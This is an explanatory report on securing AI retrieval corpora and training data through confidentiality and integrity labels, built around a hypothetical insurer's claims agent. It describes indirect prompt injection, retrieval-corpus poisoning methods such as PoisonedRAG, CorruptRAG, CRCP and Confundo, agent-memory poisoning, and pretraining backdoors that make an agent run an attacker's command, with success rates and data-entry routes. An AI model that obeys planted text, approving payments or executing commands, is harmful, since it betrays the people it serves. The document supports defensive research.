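# Treating retrieval corpora and training data as security-classified assets

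## What agents learn from and retrieve, and what it means to classify it

Security classification means marking information with a level, such as Confidential or Secret, and using that level to decide who may read or change it. Governments and armed forces used it for paper files and later built it into computers. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand recommended it for artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Classifying data is one of ten recommendations in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) for protecting the data that organizations use to train and run AI systems.

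A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Its answers depend on what it learned and on the text it is given, so anyone who can alter either can alter the answers without touching the software. Such changes can do more harm when the model works as an agent, meaning it can also use other software to send a message, change a record or approve a payment.

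### Four kinds of data

Pretraining data is the broad body of text, much of it from the web, on which a developer first trains a model. Most organizations never see it, because they buy or download the finished model. Fine-tuning data is a smaller set of examples that adapts the model to a particular job, and the organization often chooses these examples itself. Pretraining and fine-tuning both adjust the model's numerical weights. Nobody can find and delete a sentence in the weights, and deleting a source file does not change a model that has already been trained on it. NSA explains that a model's decision logic comes from data, so an attacker who manipulates the data can manipulate the logic.

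The retrieval corpus is the collection of documents that the system searches while answering or acting. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches the most relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The documents remain ordinary text that staff can read, correct and delete.

Agent memory consists of notes that an agent writes in one session and retrieves in later ones. The agent often bases these notes on user input or web pages, so an outsider with no access to the memory files may still get text into them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 135 studies of attacks, defences and tests, lists three attacks (AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA) that plant records in agent memory and so affect what the agent later retrieves, plans and does.

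A hypothetical insurer uses an agent that answers questions about claims and can approve small payments. The company holds 1,000,000 internal documents, of which 20,000 are rules that determine what a policy covers, which claims need an inspection, and when the agent may pay. The agent also reads incoming customer email and searches the web, and the company has fine-tuned its model on past claims. Staff wrote the rules, customers wrote the email and much of the text in the past claims, and anyone may have written the web pages. Text from all these sources can affect the same payment.

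### How retrieval works

Researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced RAG in 2020. It gives a model access to facts that were missing from its training or have changed since. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into building an index, searching it and generating an answer.

Building the index is part of ingestion, when a document enters the corpus. Software first splits each document into passages, or chunks. The main point gets lost in a chunk that is too long, and chunks that are too short may separate a rule from its exceptions. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

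When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The system compares this vector, q, with the vector d of a chunk. One common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The search keeps the chunks with the highest scores. Another model, the reranker, compares these chunks with the question more closely, reorders them and keeps the best k, where k is a small number that the operator sets. The system then looks up the original text of those chunks and puts it into a prompt with the question. The language model answers using these passages and what it learned in training.

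Suppose a customer of the insurer asks whether a burst pipe needs an inspection. If k is 5, the model receives five passages out of the several million that a million documents might yield. The similarity score measures how close each passage is in meaning to the question, but not who wrote it, when, or whether anyone approved it. If the company indexes its email together with its rules, a customer's message about burst pipes can therefore outrank the rule on them.

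### Planted facts and planted instructions

Poisoning means planting or altering data so that a system that learns from it or retrieves it behaves as the attacker wants. Mu and colleagues give two conditions that text planted in a retrieval corpus must both meet. It must resemble the target question closely enough to rank in the top k results, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer, even where the model learned something different in training. In experiments, a handful of planted documents has been enough.

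A planted fact is a false statement that contains no command, such as a sentence in the insurer's corpus saying that burst-pipe claims no longer need an inspection. A planted instruction tells the agent what to do, such as a line at the foot of an email ordering it to approve the attached claim. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the command reaches the agent through content it reads, not through the user's request. An attacker can also combine the two methods. Xu and colleagues describe two attacks, Phantom and ConfusedPilot, that place passages in a corpus to deliver commands later. They also note that a wrong answer can lead to an unsafe action, which for the insurer would be a payment.

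Planted facts are harder to filter out than planted commands. Software can look for commands in documents that should have none, but a false rule about inspections has the same form as a true one. To tell them apart, someone needs to know who wrote the text, who approved it and what the other rules are. Xu and colleagues find this weakness across the published defences, which often rely on poisoned text looking unusual, while many attacks now use fluent text that fits its surroundings.

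The paper counts also show a gap between research on attacks and research on defences. Of 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 poison the data before retrieval. Of 56 papers mainly about defences, only 4 work mainly on the stored data itself, by checking its integrity, tracing its origin or repairing it. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and are weak evidence of how often criminals use a method. But an organization that wants to label and control its corpus will find few published tests of those measures.

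### Secrecy and integrity

Information security has three traditional aims, which Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* illustrates with a payroll system. Confidentiality keeps an employee from finding out the boss's salary. Integrity keeps employees from changing their own salaries. Availability means the paychecks come out on time. Poisoning is mostly an attack on integrity, though planted text that makes an agent refuse legitimate questions attacks availability.

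Classification developed around confidentiality. Kenneth Biba remarked on this in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force: until then, people had taken security to mean control over who sees classified information. The standard rules for that purpose came from David Bell and Leonard La Padula, also at the research organization MITRE. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates them for subjects (people, or programs acting for them) and objects (such as files):

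- No reading up. A subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification.
- No writing down. A subject may write to an object only if the object's classification is at least as high as the level at which the subject is currently working.

The ban on writing to a lower classification level guards against malicious programs. Without it, a program running with the rights of someone cleared for Secret could copy Secret text into an unclassified file, where anyone could read it. Bell and La Padula exempted subjects that the organization trusts to put information only where it belongs.

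Biba reversed both rules. Each subject s and object o receives an integrity level, il, and the strict version of the policy is as follows:

- No reading down. A subject may read an object only if il(o) ≥ il(s).
- No writing up. A subject may write to an object only if il(s) ≥ il(o).

These rules guarantee that text from an unreliable file can never reach a more trusted one, however many programs handle it. Suppose one program reads file 1 and writes file 2, and another reads file 2 and writes file 3. Each program's level can be no higher than that of the file it reads and no lower than that of the file it writes, so the levels along the chain can only stay the same or fall. MITRE notes that the guarantee depends on how well the levels were originally assigned. The rules also do little to protect against honest mistakes by someone with sufficient rights.

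Biba set an object's level by how much damage sabotaging it could do. That works for the insurer's payment rules. For incoming text, the level has to reflect how far anyone may rely on it, given its source, because a stranger's email can do great damage but deserves very little trust.

The two sets of rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same document. The insurer's payment rules are confidential because they would help a fraudster, and they need high integrity because the agent relies on them to pay claims. The program that files incoming customer email ranks low on both confidentiality and integrity.

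| What the email program tries to do | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payment rules | Refused, as reading up | Allowed |
| Add a line to the payment rules | Allowed, since this reveals nothing | Refused, as writing up |

Under the Bell-LaPadula level rules alone, the email program could append a paragraph to the payment rules. To prevent that, the insurer would have to rely on the list of permissions that the full model adds for each subject and object.

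Each document needs a confidentiality label, which marks who may read it, and a separate integrity label, which marks how far it may be relied on. MITRE gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs use it, so they must all be able to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. A single security level cannot let everyone read a file and also stop them from changing it.

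The confidentiality rules are the wrong ones for poisoning, and formal proof does not change that. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* shows that the theorem supporters cited in favour of the model also holds for a version with the writing rule reversed, in which secret text may flow into a newspaper. The theorem shows that a system that starts in line with its rules, and never makes a change that breaks them, stays in line with them. It does not show that the rules are right for the harm in question.

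Under Biba's strict rules, however, an agent with enough integrity to approve payments could not read customer email at all, which would defeat the insurer's purpose in having one. MITRE acknowledges that strict integrity puts many objects out of reach and describes two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least reliable thing it has read. The insurer's agent could open an email but would then lose the right to approve payments until someone restarted it. Under the ring policy, a subject may read anything and keeps its level, so it must check for itself that what it reads is sound. Biba recommended the strict policy as the strongest practicable protection and suggested the ring policy where the strict one proved too cumbersome. The ring policy suits a program that can validate its input, so it is a poor fit for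 a language model that accepts a well-written false rule.

### What the joint guidance recommends

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, the announcement from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to adopt the guidance. It is advice, with no penalty for ignoring it. The ten practices, in brief, are:

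1. Use reliable sources, and record where data came from and how it changed in a signed log that allows only additions.
2. Verify that data has not changed in storage or transit, using cryptographic hashes (short codes that no longer match if the file changes).
3. Sign original datasets digitally, and have whoever revises them sign the revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data and use access controls.
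6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Keep data on certified storage devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as replacing personal details with realistic substitutes.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Repeat the risk assessment as threats change.

In practice 5, NSA advises organizations to classify data in the older sense, by its sensitivity and the protection it needs, and then to match encryption and access controls to each category. Access controls can also protect integrity if they limit who may write. But the guidance deals with integrity mostly in practices 1 to 3, through logs, hashes and signatures, and does not turn the results into a second label. It borrows the US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which is the degree to which data can be trusted, given its provenance and history and whether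 it has changed unexpectedly. An organization could record that degree on each document as an integrity label.

The missing integrity label matters most for an agent's output. Under Practice 5, an AI system's output should generally carry the same classification as its input. For secrecy, this fits how military labels combine. In Sandhu's account, a mixture of Secret and Unclassified material is Secret. Integrity labels combine in the opposite direction, and under the low-water mark policy the mixture takes the lowest level of its inputs. If the insurer's agent answers a question using a confidential payment rule and a web page, the answer is as secret as the rule but only as reliable as the web page. With only a sensitivity label, the insurer would file that answer as Confidential, and the next agent to retrieve it could not tell from the label that part of it came from a web page.

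## How little it takes to poison a retrieval corpus

Labelling documents by reliability is worth the money only if a small amount of bad text can change an agent's answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) first made the claim that it can in *PoisonedRAG*. They planted five short texts for each chosen question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts, and the system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. Later researchers needed only one text per question. Others found that the original attack mostly fails when a system splits and reranks its documents, then designed attacks that work on those systems too.

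### Five texts among 2.7 million

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a set of questions and a wrong answer for each, and can add a few texts per question to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or inspect or query the language model. Zou and colleagues tested two levels of access to the retriever, the part of the system that scores and selects passages. The attacker has no access to it in the black-box setting and has its parameters in the white-box setting, which is realistic where an operator uses a publicly available retriever.

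The attacker chooses the set of planted texts, Γ, to maximize this quantity:

(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

This expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions for which the model gives the attacker's answer. M is the number of target questions, Qᵢ is one of them, and Rᵢ is the wrong answer the attacker chose for it. D is the clean corpus, and D ∪ Γ is that corpus plus the planted texts. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k passages that the search returns, and LLM(...) is the model's answer given those passages. 1[...] equals 1 when that answer is the attacker's and 0 otherwise.

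A planted text raises this number only if it ranks in the top k and changes the model's answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They check the generation condition by giving a model only the planted text, because a text that works alone is more likely to work among other passages.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted such texts, the attack succeeded on 3% of the Natural Questions targets. Random-looking strings tuned to rank high succeeded on 1%. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each text from two parts, one for each condition.

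Plain false statements, with nothing added to help them rank, did much better. Five such statements per question succeeded on 69% of targets from Natural Questions, 57% from MS MARCO and 100% from HotpotQA, all standard sets of test questions. This suggests that an organization can have the problem without an attacker. If the insurer's staff have copied an outdated rule into several documents, those copies could mislead the agent in much the same way.

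For the main test, Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each set, ten at a time. The system retrieved five passages per question and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model. Without an attack, the system correctly answered 70% of the target questions from Natural Questions. The table gives the black-box results.

| Source of the questions | Corpus | Clean texts | Success rate | Planted texts per question, as a share |
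|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 97% | 1 in 536,000 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 99% | 1 in 1,047,000 |
| MS MARCO | Web pages | 8,841,823 | 91% | 1 in 1,768,000 |
| Natural Questions | Larger Wikipedia collection | 21,015,324 | 95% | 1 in 4,203,000 |

For Natural Questions, five texts are about 0.00019% of the corpus. The black-box attack succeeded 88% to 97% of the time on that dataset across eight language models, all from 2023 or earlier. With PaLM 2, the success rate was 97% whether or not the attacker knew the retriever's parameters, so keeping the choice of retriever secret would not have helped. Writing each text took fewer than three calls to GPT-4 on average.

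### Why a large corpus gives little protection

The search ranks passages against each other, so the total number of documents hardly matters. A single planted text p reaches the model whenever fewer than k clean passages score higher than it does:

|{d ∈ D : S(Q, d) > S(Q, p)}| < k

S is the similarity score between the question and a passage. Only passages that closely match the same question can outrank a planted text, so if the insurer adds a million documents about motor claims, a planted text about burst pipes keeps its rank on questions about burst pipes.

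Usually, few texts in a corpus are relevant to any one query. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 50 Natural Questions queries on a clean corpus and had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five results. For most queries, fewer than three of the five were relevant, so five well-made planted texts can fill all five places. The results for the larger Wikipedia collection in the table support this. It holds almost eight times as many texts as the standard Natural Questions corpus, but the success rate was only two percentage points lower.

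The insurer's index has several million passages, as did the ones Zou and colleagues attacked, so its size is no reason to assume it is safe.

Retrieving more passages per query gives some protection against poisoning. In PoisonedRAG, the attack succeeded less often once the number of retrieved passages exceeded the number of planted texts, because clean passages filled the remaining places. But an attacker who can plant five texts can often plant ten, and retrieving more passages also brings more irrelevant material into the prompt.

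More elaborate systems were less vulnerable but far from safe. Zou and colleagues' black-box attack succeeded on 73–87% of questions against Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that check the quality or relevance of search results. Against an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching until it has an answer, the attack succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO. The agent writes its own search queries, which may differ from the question the attacker prepared for, and this may explain part of the drop.

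### One text per question

Five planted texts usually outnumber the clean passages that support the right answer. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack, CorruptRAG, for an attacker who can plant only one text. The attacker must also know the correct answer, which Zhang and colleagues consider easy to get by asking the system beforehand. The planted text presents that answer as out of date, so that the model discounts the passages supporting it.

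Two versions of CorruptRAG, tested on 100 Natural Questions targets, had success rates of 85–97% across GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Black-box PoisonedRAG, limited to one text per question, succeeded 52–69% of the time on the same models. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, CorruptRAG's success rates were 84–98%.

Diluting the planted text with clean material did little to stop CorruptRAG. Its success rate stayed roughly level as Zhang and colleagues raised k, the number of texts retrieved, from 5 to 30. They also tried a defence that supplies the model with more correct text. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, this defence cut the success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but that of CorruptRAG only from about 96% to about 80%.

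This design is a particular problem for any organization whose rules change. When the insurer amends a rule on inspections, the genuine notice also includes a statement that the earlier rule no longer applies. A model that follows the newer statement is usually right, so detecting a forgery requires a record of who issued the notice.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (September 2026) took the idea further with a single document that gives an invented history of how the accepted answer changed. They tested it on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The attack succeeded in 86–91% of cases on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO.

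These figures are weaker evidence about large corpora than they appear. Lu and colleagues indexed only the clean passages associated with their sampled questions, which came to 115 to 127 passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. They then added 100 planted documents, one per question, so almost half of the Natural Questions index was poisoned. Each figure also comes from a single run, and different attacks may have been tested on different questions, so ToxicRAG's lead of 0 to 11 percentage points over the best rival could be partly chance. The experiment is better evidence that small models base their answers on a planted document once it is in the prompt.

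Success rates also differ between studies of the same attack. Zhang and colleagues measured 89–97% on Natural Questions for the simpler version of CorruptRAG, while Lu and colleagues measured 47–58% for the same version with different language models, a different retriever and a stricter definition of success. An organization therefore has to test its own system to know its exposure.

### Splitting and reranking

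In their main tests, these researchers left out splitting and reranking, which many working systems use, so each planted text competed whole and the top results went straight to the model. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, published in June 2026, measured how much a planted document loses when software cuts it up. Their signal retention rate compares the best-matching chunk c with the whole planted document P:

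SRR = max S(Q, c) / S(Q, P)

A rate of 1 means one chunk matches the question as well as the whole document does. In the tests, rerankers no longer reliably passed the chunk on to the model when the rate fell below about 0.70.

With chunks of 128 characters, the median rate was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, and 0.30 and 0.34 for two newer attacks, Joint-GCG and RAG Paradox. Every planted document fell below the threshold. With chunks of 512 characters, the medians were about 0.39 higher, or close to 0.70. But a chunk of 128 characters, the smallest setting, holds only about twenty English words, too few for most rules and their exceptions.

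Nie and colleagues then ran the attacks end to end on Natural Questions with six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. They added their own attack, CRCP, which they built to survive splitting and reranking.

| Attack | Search only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 86–93% | 12–15% |
| RAG Paradox | 90–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 90–96% | 28–33% |
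| CRCP | 91–96% | 92–96% |

Chunking and reranking thus defeated most of the older attacks, though neither was intended as a defence. They did not stop CRCP, an attack that prepares a document so that its pieces still work under different chunk sizes and still score well with a reranker. Even with 128-character chunks, CRCP succeeded on 80–85% of Natural Questions targets when the system embedded each chunk separately, and on 70–77% when the system embedded the whole document before dividing it.

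CRCP requires more of the attacker, who in the main version refines the text using openly available models of the same type as the target's. When Nie and colleagues optimized the text for the search alone, the success rate fell to 14%, about the same as PoisonedRAG's.

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assumed a less informed attacker, who cannot query the target system and does not know its chunk size, retriever or language model. They trained a small language model to write the planted texts, rewarding it when a text still worked after a random cut and with reworded questions. The texts averaged about 31 words, and each sat inside a longer, harmless-looking document. The target system used chunks of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and passed the top three to its language model.

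Confundo succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books with Llama3-8b, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best older attack. Its success rate stayed between 86% and 92% when Hu and colleagues changed the language model in the target system, including to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the questions lowered Confundo's rate by 7%, while older attacks lost a further 40–50%. Confundo could also slant opinions, raising the share of negative answers to controversial questions from 6% to 60% in a system using Qwen3-8b.

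Hu and colleagues found reranking to be a weaker defense than Nie and colleagues did. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a reranker lowered Confundo's success rate only from 88% to 78% and left AuthChain's almost unchanged at 55%. In Nie and colleagues' tests, CRCP's success rate with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56% when they stopped optimizing it for the reranker. The studies used different questions, rerankers and numbers of passages, so either result may hold for a given system. An organization that bought a reranker to improve search quality can't rely on it as a security control without testing it.

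The type of search also matters. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested an attack that needs two planted documents to appear together in the top five results. In a corpus of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum, this happened in 19 of 50 attempts when the system compared only vectors, and in none of 50 when it also scored the words that a document shares with the question. An attack adapted to both kinds of scoring raised the rate to 20–44%, but Thornton tested it on a sample of only 2,000 documents.

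Thornton also gave the planted documents directly to newer language models, testing each on 15 scenarios. The attack worked in 93% of scenarios with Llama 4 and in 47% even with GPT-5.3, the most resistant model. Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank the models precisely, but the choice of model clearly made a difference.

These changes to the pipeline are worth making because keyword scoring and reranking also improve ordinary search, but they protect only against attackers who haven't planned for them. Preventing an attacker from adding a poisoned document works against both old and new attacks.

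### What counts as a successful attack

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, so a reply that quotes the false claim to reject it also counts. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, October 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

In a test of PoisonedRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, using Llama-3-8B and one planted passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, classified only 35 replies as endorsing that answer and 9 as unclear. With the clean corpus, 17 replies contained the attacker's answer, by mistake or in passing. On Natural Questions, 64 replies to the poisoned corpus contained the attacker's answer and 42 endorsed it.

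Dahal and Xiong compared the judge with human reviewers on 95 replies. The judge gave a definite verdict on 69, of which 64 matched the human reviewers, and marked the other 26 as uncertain. The true rate of endorsement may therefore be somewhat above 35%. A system that approves payments has a serious weakness if one passage per question can change even a third of its answers.

Zou and colleagues had checked their string-matching counts by hand and found a much smaller gap, at most five percentage points in the black-box setting. They planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five passages, so the model often received no clean passage to contradict the false ones. With only one planted text, the retrieved passages disagree and the model's answer sometimes mentions this, so string matching is probably most misleading in that setting.

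Removing the planted passages gives firmer evidence that they caused the change. Of the 60 HotpotQA replies that contained the attacker's answer, 46 had not contained it with the clean corpus. When Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passages and asked again, the answer disappeared from 45 of those 46. In the runs with a budget of five, they also tested the planted passages one at a time. A single passage was enough to reproduce the attacker's answer in all 96 affected HotpotQA replies and in 91 of 92 from Natural Questions. This supports the claim that one text often suffices, without comparing rates across papers.

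The success rate can mislead about defences too. A defence may remove the attacker's answer from some replies and introduce it into others, and the success rate shows only the net change. Dahal and Xiong adapted TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and compares the rest with the model's internal knowledge. By string matching, it prevented the attacker's answer in 20 replies and introduced it in 20 others, leaving the total at 60. Manual review of those 40 cases confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the defended model had mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

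By the judge's count, endorsements fell from 35 to 11. A simple prompt telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised them from 35 to 61. An organization buying a defence should ask how many false answers the model endorsed with and without it, and how the defence affects clean questions. The count of false answers should cover attacks of several sizes, because one detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 affected replies when each question had one planted passage, but none of 96 when each had five.

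### Getting text in and guessing the questions

All these results assume that the attacker can get text into the corpus and knows roughly what people will ask. The experimenters inserted their documents themselves. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular organization gives outsiders such access, and none of these studies measured how often real attackers get it. A 97% success rate is the chance of changing an answer once the text is in the index, so it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

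Guessing the questions is the easier part. When Zou and colleagues reworded the target questions after planting five texts for each, black-box success on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested how much of a question the attacker needs to know. They used scientific claims as queries over a corpus of 5,183 documents, and planted five documents per query containing some of its words. For 162 long queries, they recorded how often a planted document reached the top ten of a search that combined keywords with meaning:

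- With two randomly chosen words, about 20% of the query's significant terms, a planted document appeared for 39.5% of queries.
- With four words, about 40% of the terms, it appeared for 89.5%.

Sung and colleagues tested retrieval but did not measure how many answers would have changed, and their corpus was small. Still, their results show that an attacker who knows the topic and a few likely words often does not need the exact question.

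The questions the insurer's customers ask are easy to predict, because its policies are public and thousands of people ask about common problems such as burst pipes and stolen bicycles. A dishonest claimant has an even easier task. The agent will look up the rules for their claim, so they choose the question as well as the planted text.

Access to the corpus varies much more. Zou and colleagues name three routes: editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages, and acting as a company insider. They cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Thornton adds user-submitted content and compromised data pipelines. These routes apply to the insurer as follows.

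| Material the agent searches | Who can add text | Does the assumption hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone | Yes |
| Customer email and attached files | Anyone who writes to the company | Yes |
| Past claims | Customers, through the text that staff copy into the file | Yes, in part |
| Internal wiki and shared folders | Any employee, or anyone using an employee's account | Yes, for an insider |
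| Approved payment rules | A few named staff | Only if one of them, or one of their accounts, turns hostile |

Some web pages may be poisoned as a defense rather than an attack. Hu and colleagues propose that website owners use Confundo to stop others from reusing their content without permission. They built a home page for a fictitious academic and protected it with text that human visitors cannot see. A system that had copied the unprotected version could answer 40 questions about the person, compared with 2 after copying the protected version. If the practice spreads, a company that copies web pages into its corpus could take in false statements from site owners who have never heard of the company, and an employee who checks the page in a browser would see nothing wrong.

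The approved rules are the insurer's best-protected material, but strict limits on who may edit them do not help much if the same index also holds customer email that can outrank them.

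## How little it takes to poison training data

Poisoned training data is harder to undo than a poisoned corpus, because deleting the file doesn't change a model already trained on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in every size of model they trained. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

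An organization that buys its model, as the insurer does, takes on the risk that the pretraining data was poisoned. It can label and check only its own fine-tuning examples.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (numerical weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

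Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token. A rise of 50 indicated visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size.

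The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. An earlier pretraining experiment had let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length it would take to reach that share.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
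| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attacker who must poison a fixed percentage of the training data has to write more documents as the dataset grows. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker's work stays the same, while the developer collects more pages that an attacker might have written. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text.

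They also tested another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Neither backdoor does much harm, and a model with 13 billion parameters is far smaller than the leading models. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour such as bypassing safety rules. The main experiments measured the models straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

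### A more harmful backdoor took more documents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Every model then had three stages of clean training, which used example answers, preferences between answers, and command-line tasks with automatic scoring. The attacker could only add text to the pretraining data.

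One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary-looking type of file path that could appear in a user's own request. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of prompts containing the file path and 10.5% of prompts containing the rare string.

These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. This measure fits an attacker who can try many times, but it makes the figures hard to compare with other studies. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The file-path attack also worked better on larger models, with its 32-attempt success rate rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as model size increased.

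A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. With 250 documents, neither trigger worked in any of five runs across the three model sizes. Each of these smaller amounts had only one run per setting, and 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000, so the low rates are noisy. Still, the 250 figure clearly applies to a simple backdoor and isn't a general threshold. An organization can't assume that a training set with fewer than 250 suspicious documents is safe, or that 250 would be enough for every attack.

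The percentage does matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the loss of quality on clean text as the poisoned share, ε, increased:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · εᵃ

P is the model's perplexity on clean text, where lower is better, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Causing general damage therefore requires poisoning a share of the data, and the damage shows up in ordinary quality tests. A backdoor may not show up in those tests. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests with poisoned training data and 58.3% without it.

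### How poison could enter web data

Anthropic argues that attackers have always found it harder to get their text into a training set than to write enough documents. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two ways to get text in.

The first attack uses expired web domains. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. If the owner of a listed domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and serve different contents to everyone who downloads the dataset later. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, at about $60. Publishing a hash of the original contents with each address would let users detect the change.

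The second uses Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its text for others to copy. If an attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, the snapshot includes the edit even if volunteers soon undo it on the live site. The 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia comes from this work, and Souly and colleagues equate it to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. These figures describe conditions in 2023 and concern sources that a developer can name and watch.

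Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments posted on other people's pages. They estimated the chance that an attempted comment ends up in a training set:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(crawler's text contains the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

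To estimate the first term, they looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They replaced real comments in the archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through the published tools used to build Dolma 3, a newer version of Dolma.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment is in the text extracted from the page | 71.9% |
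| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

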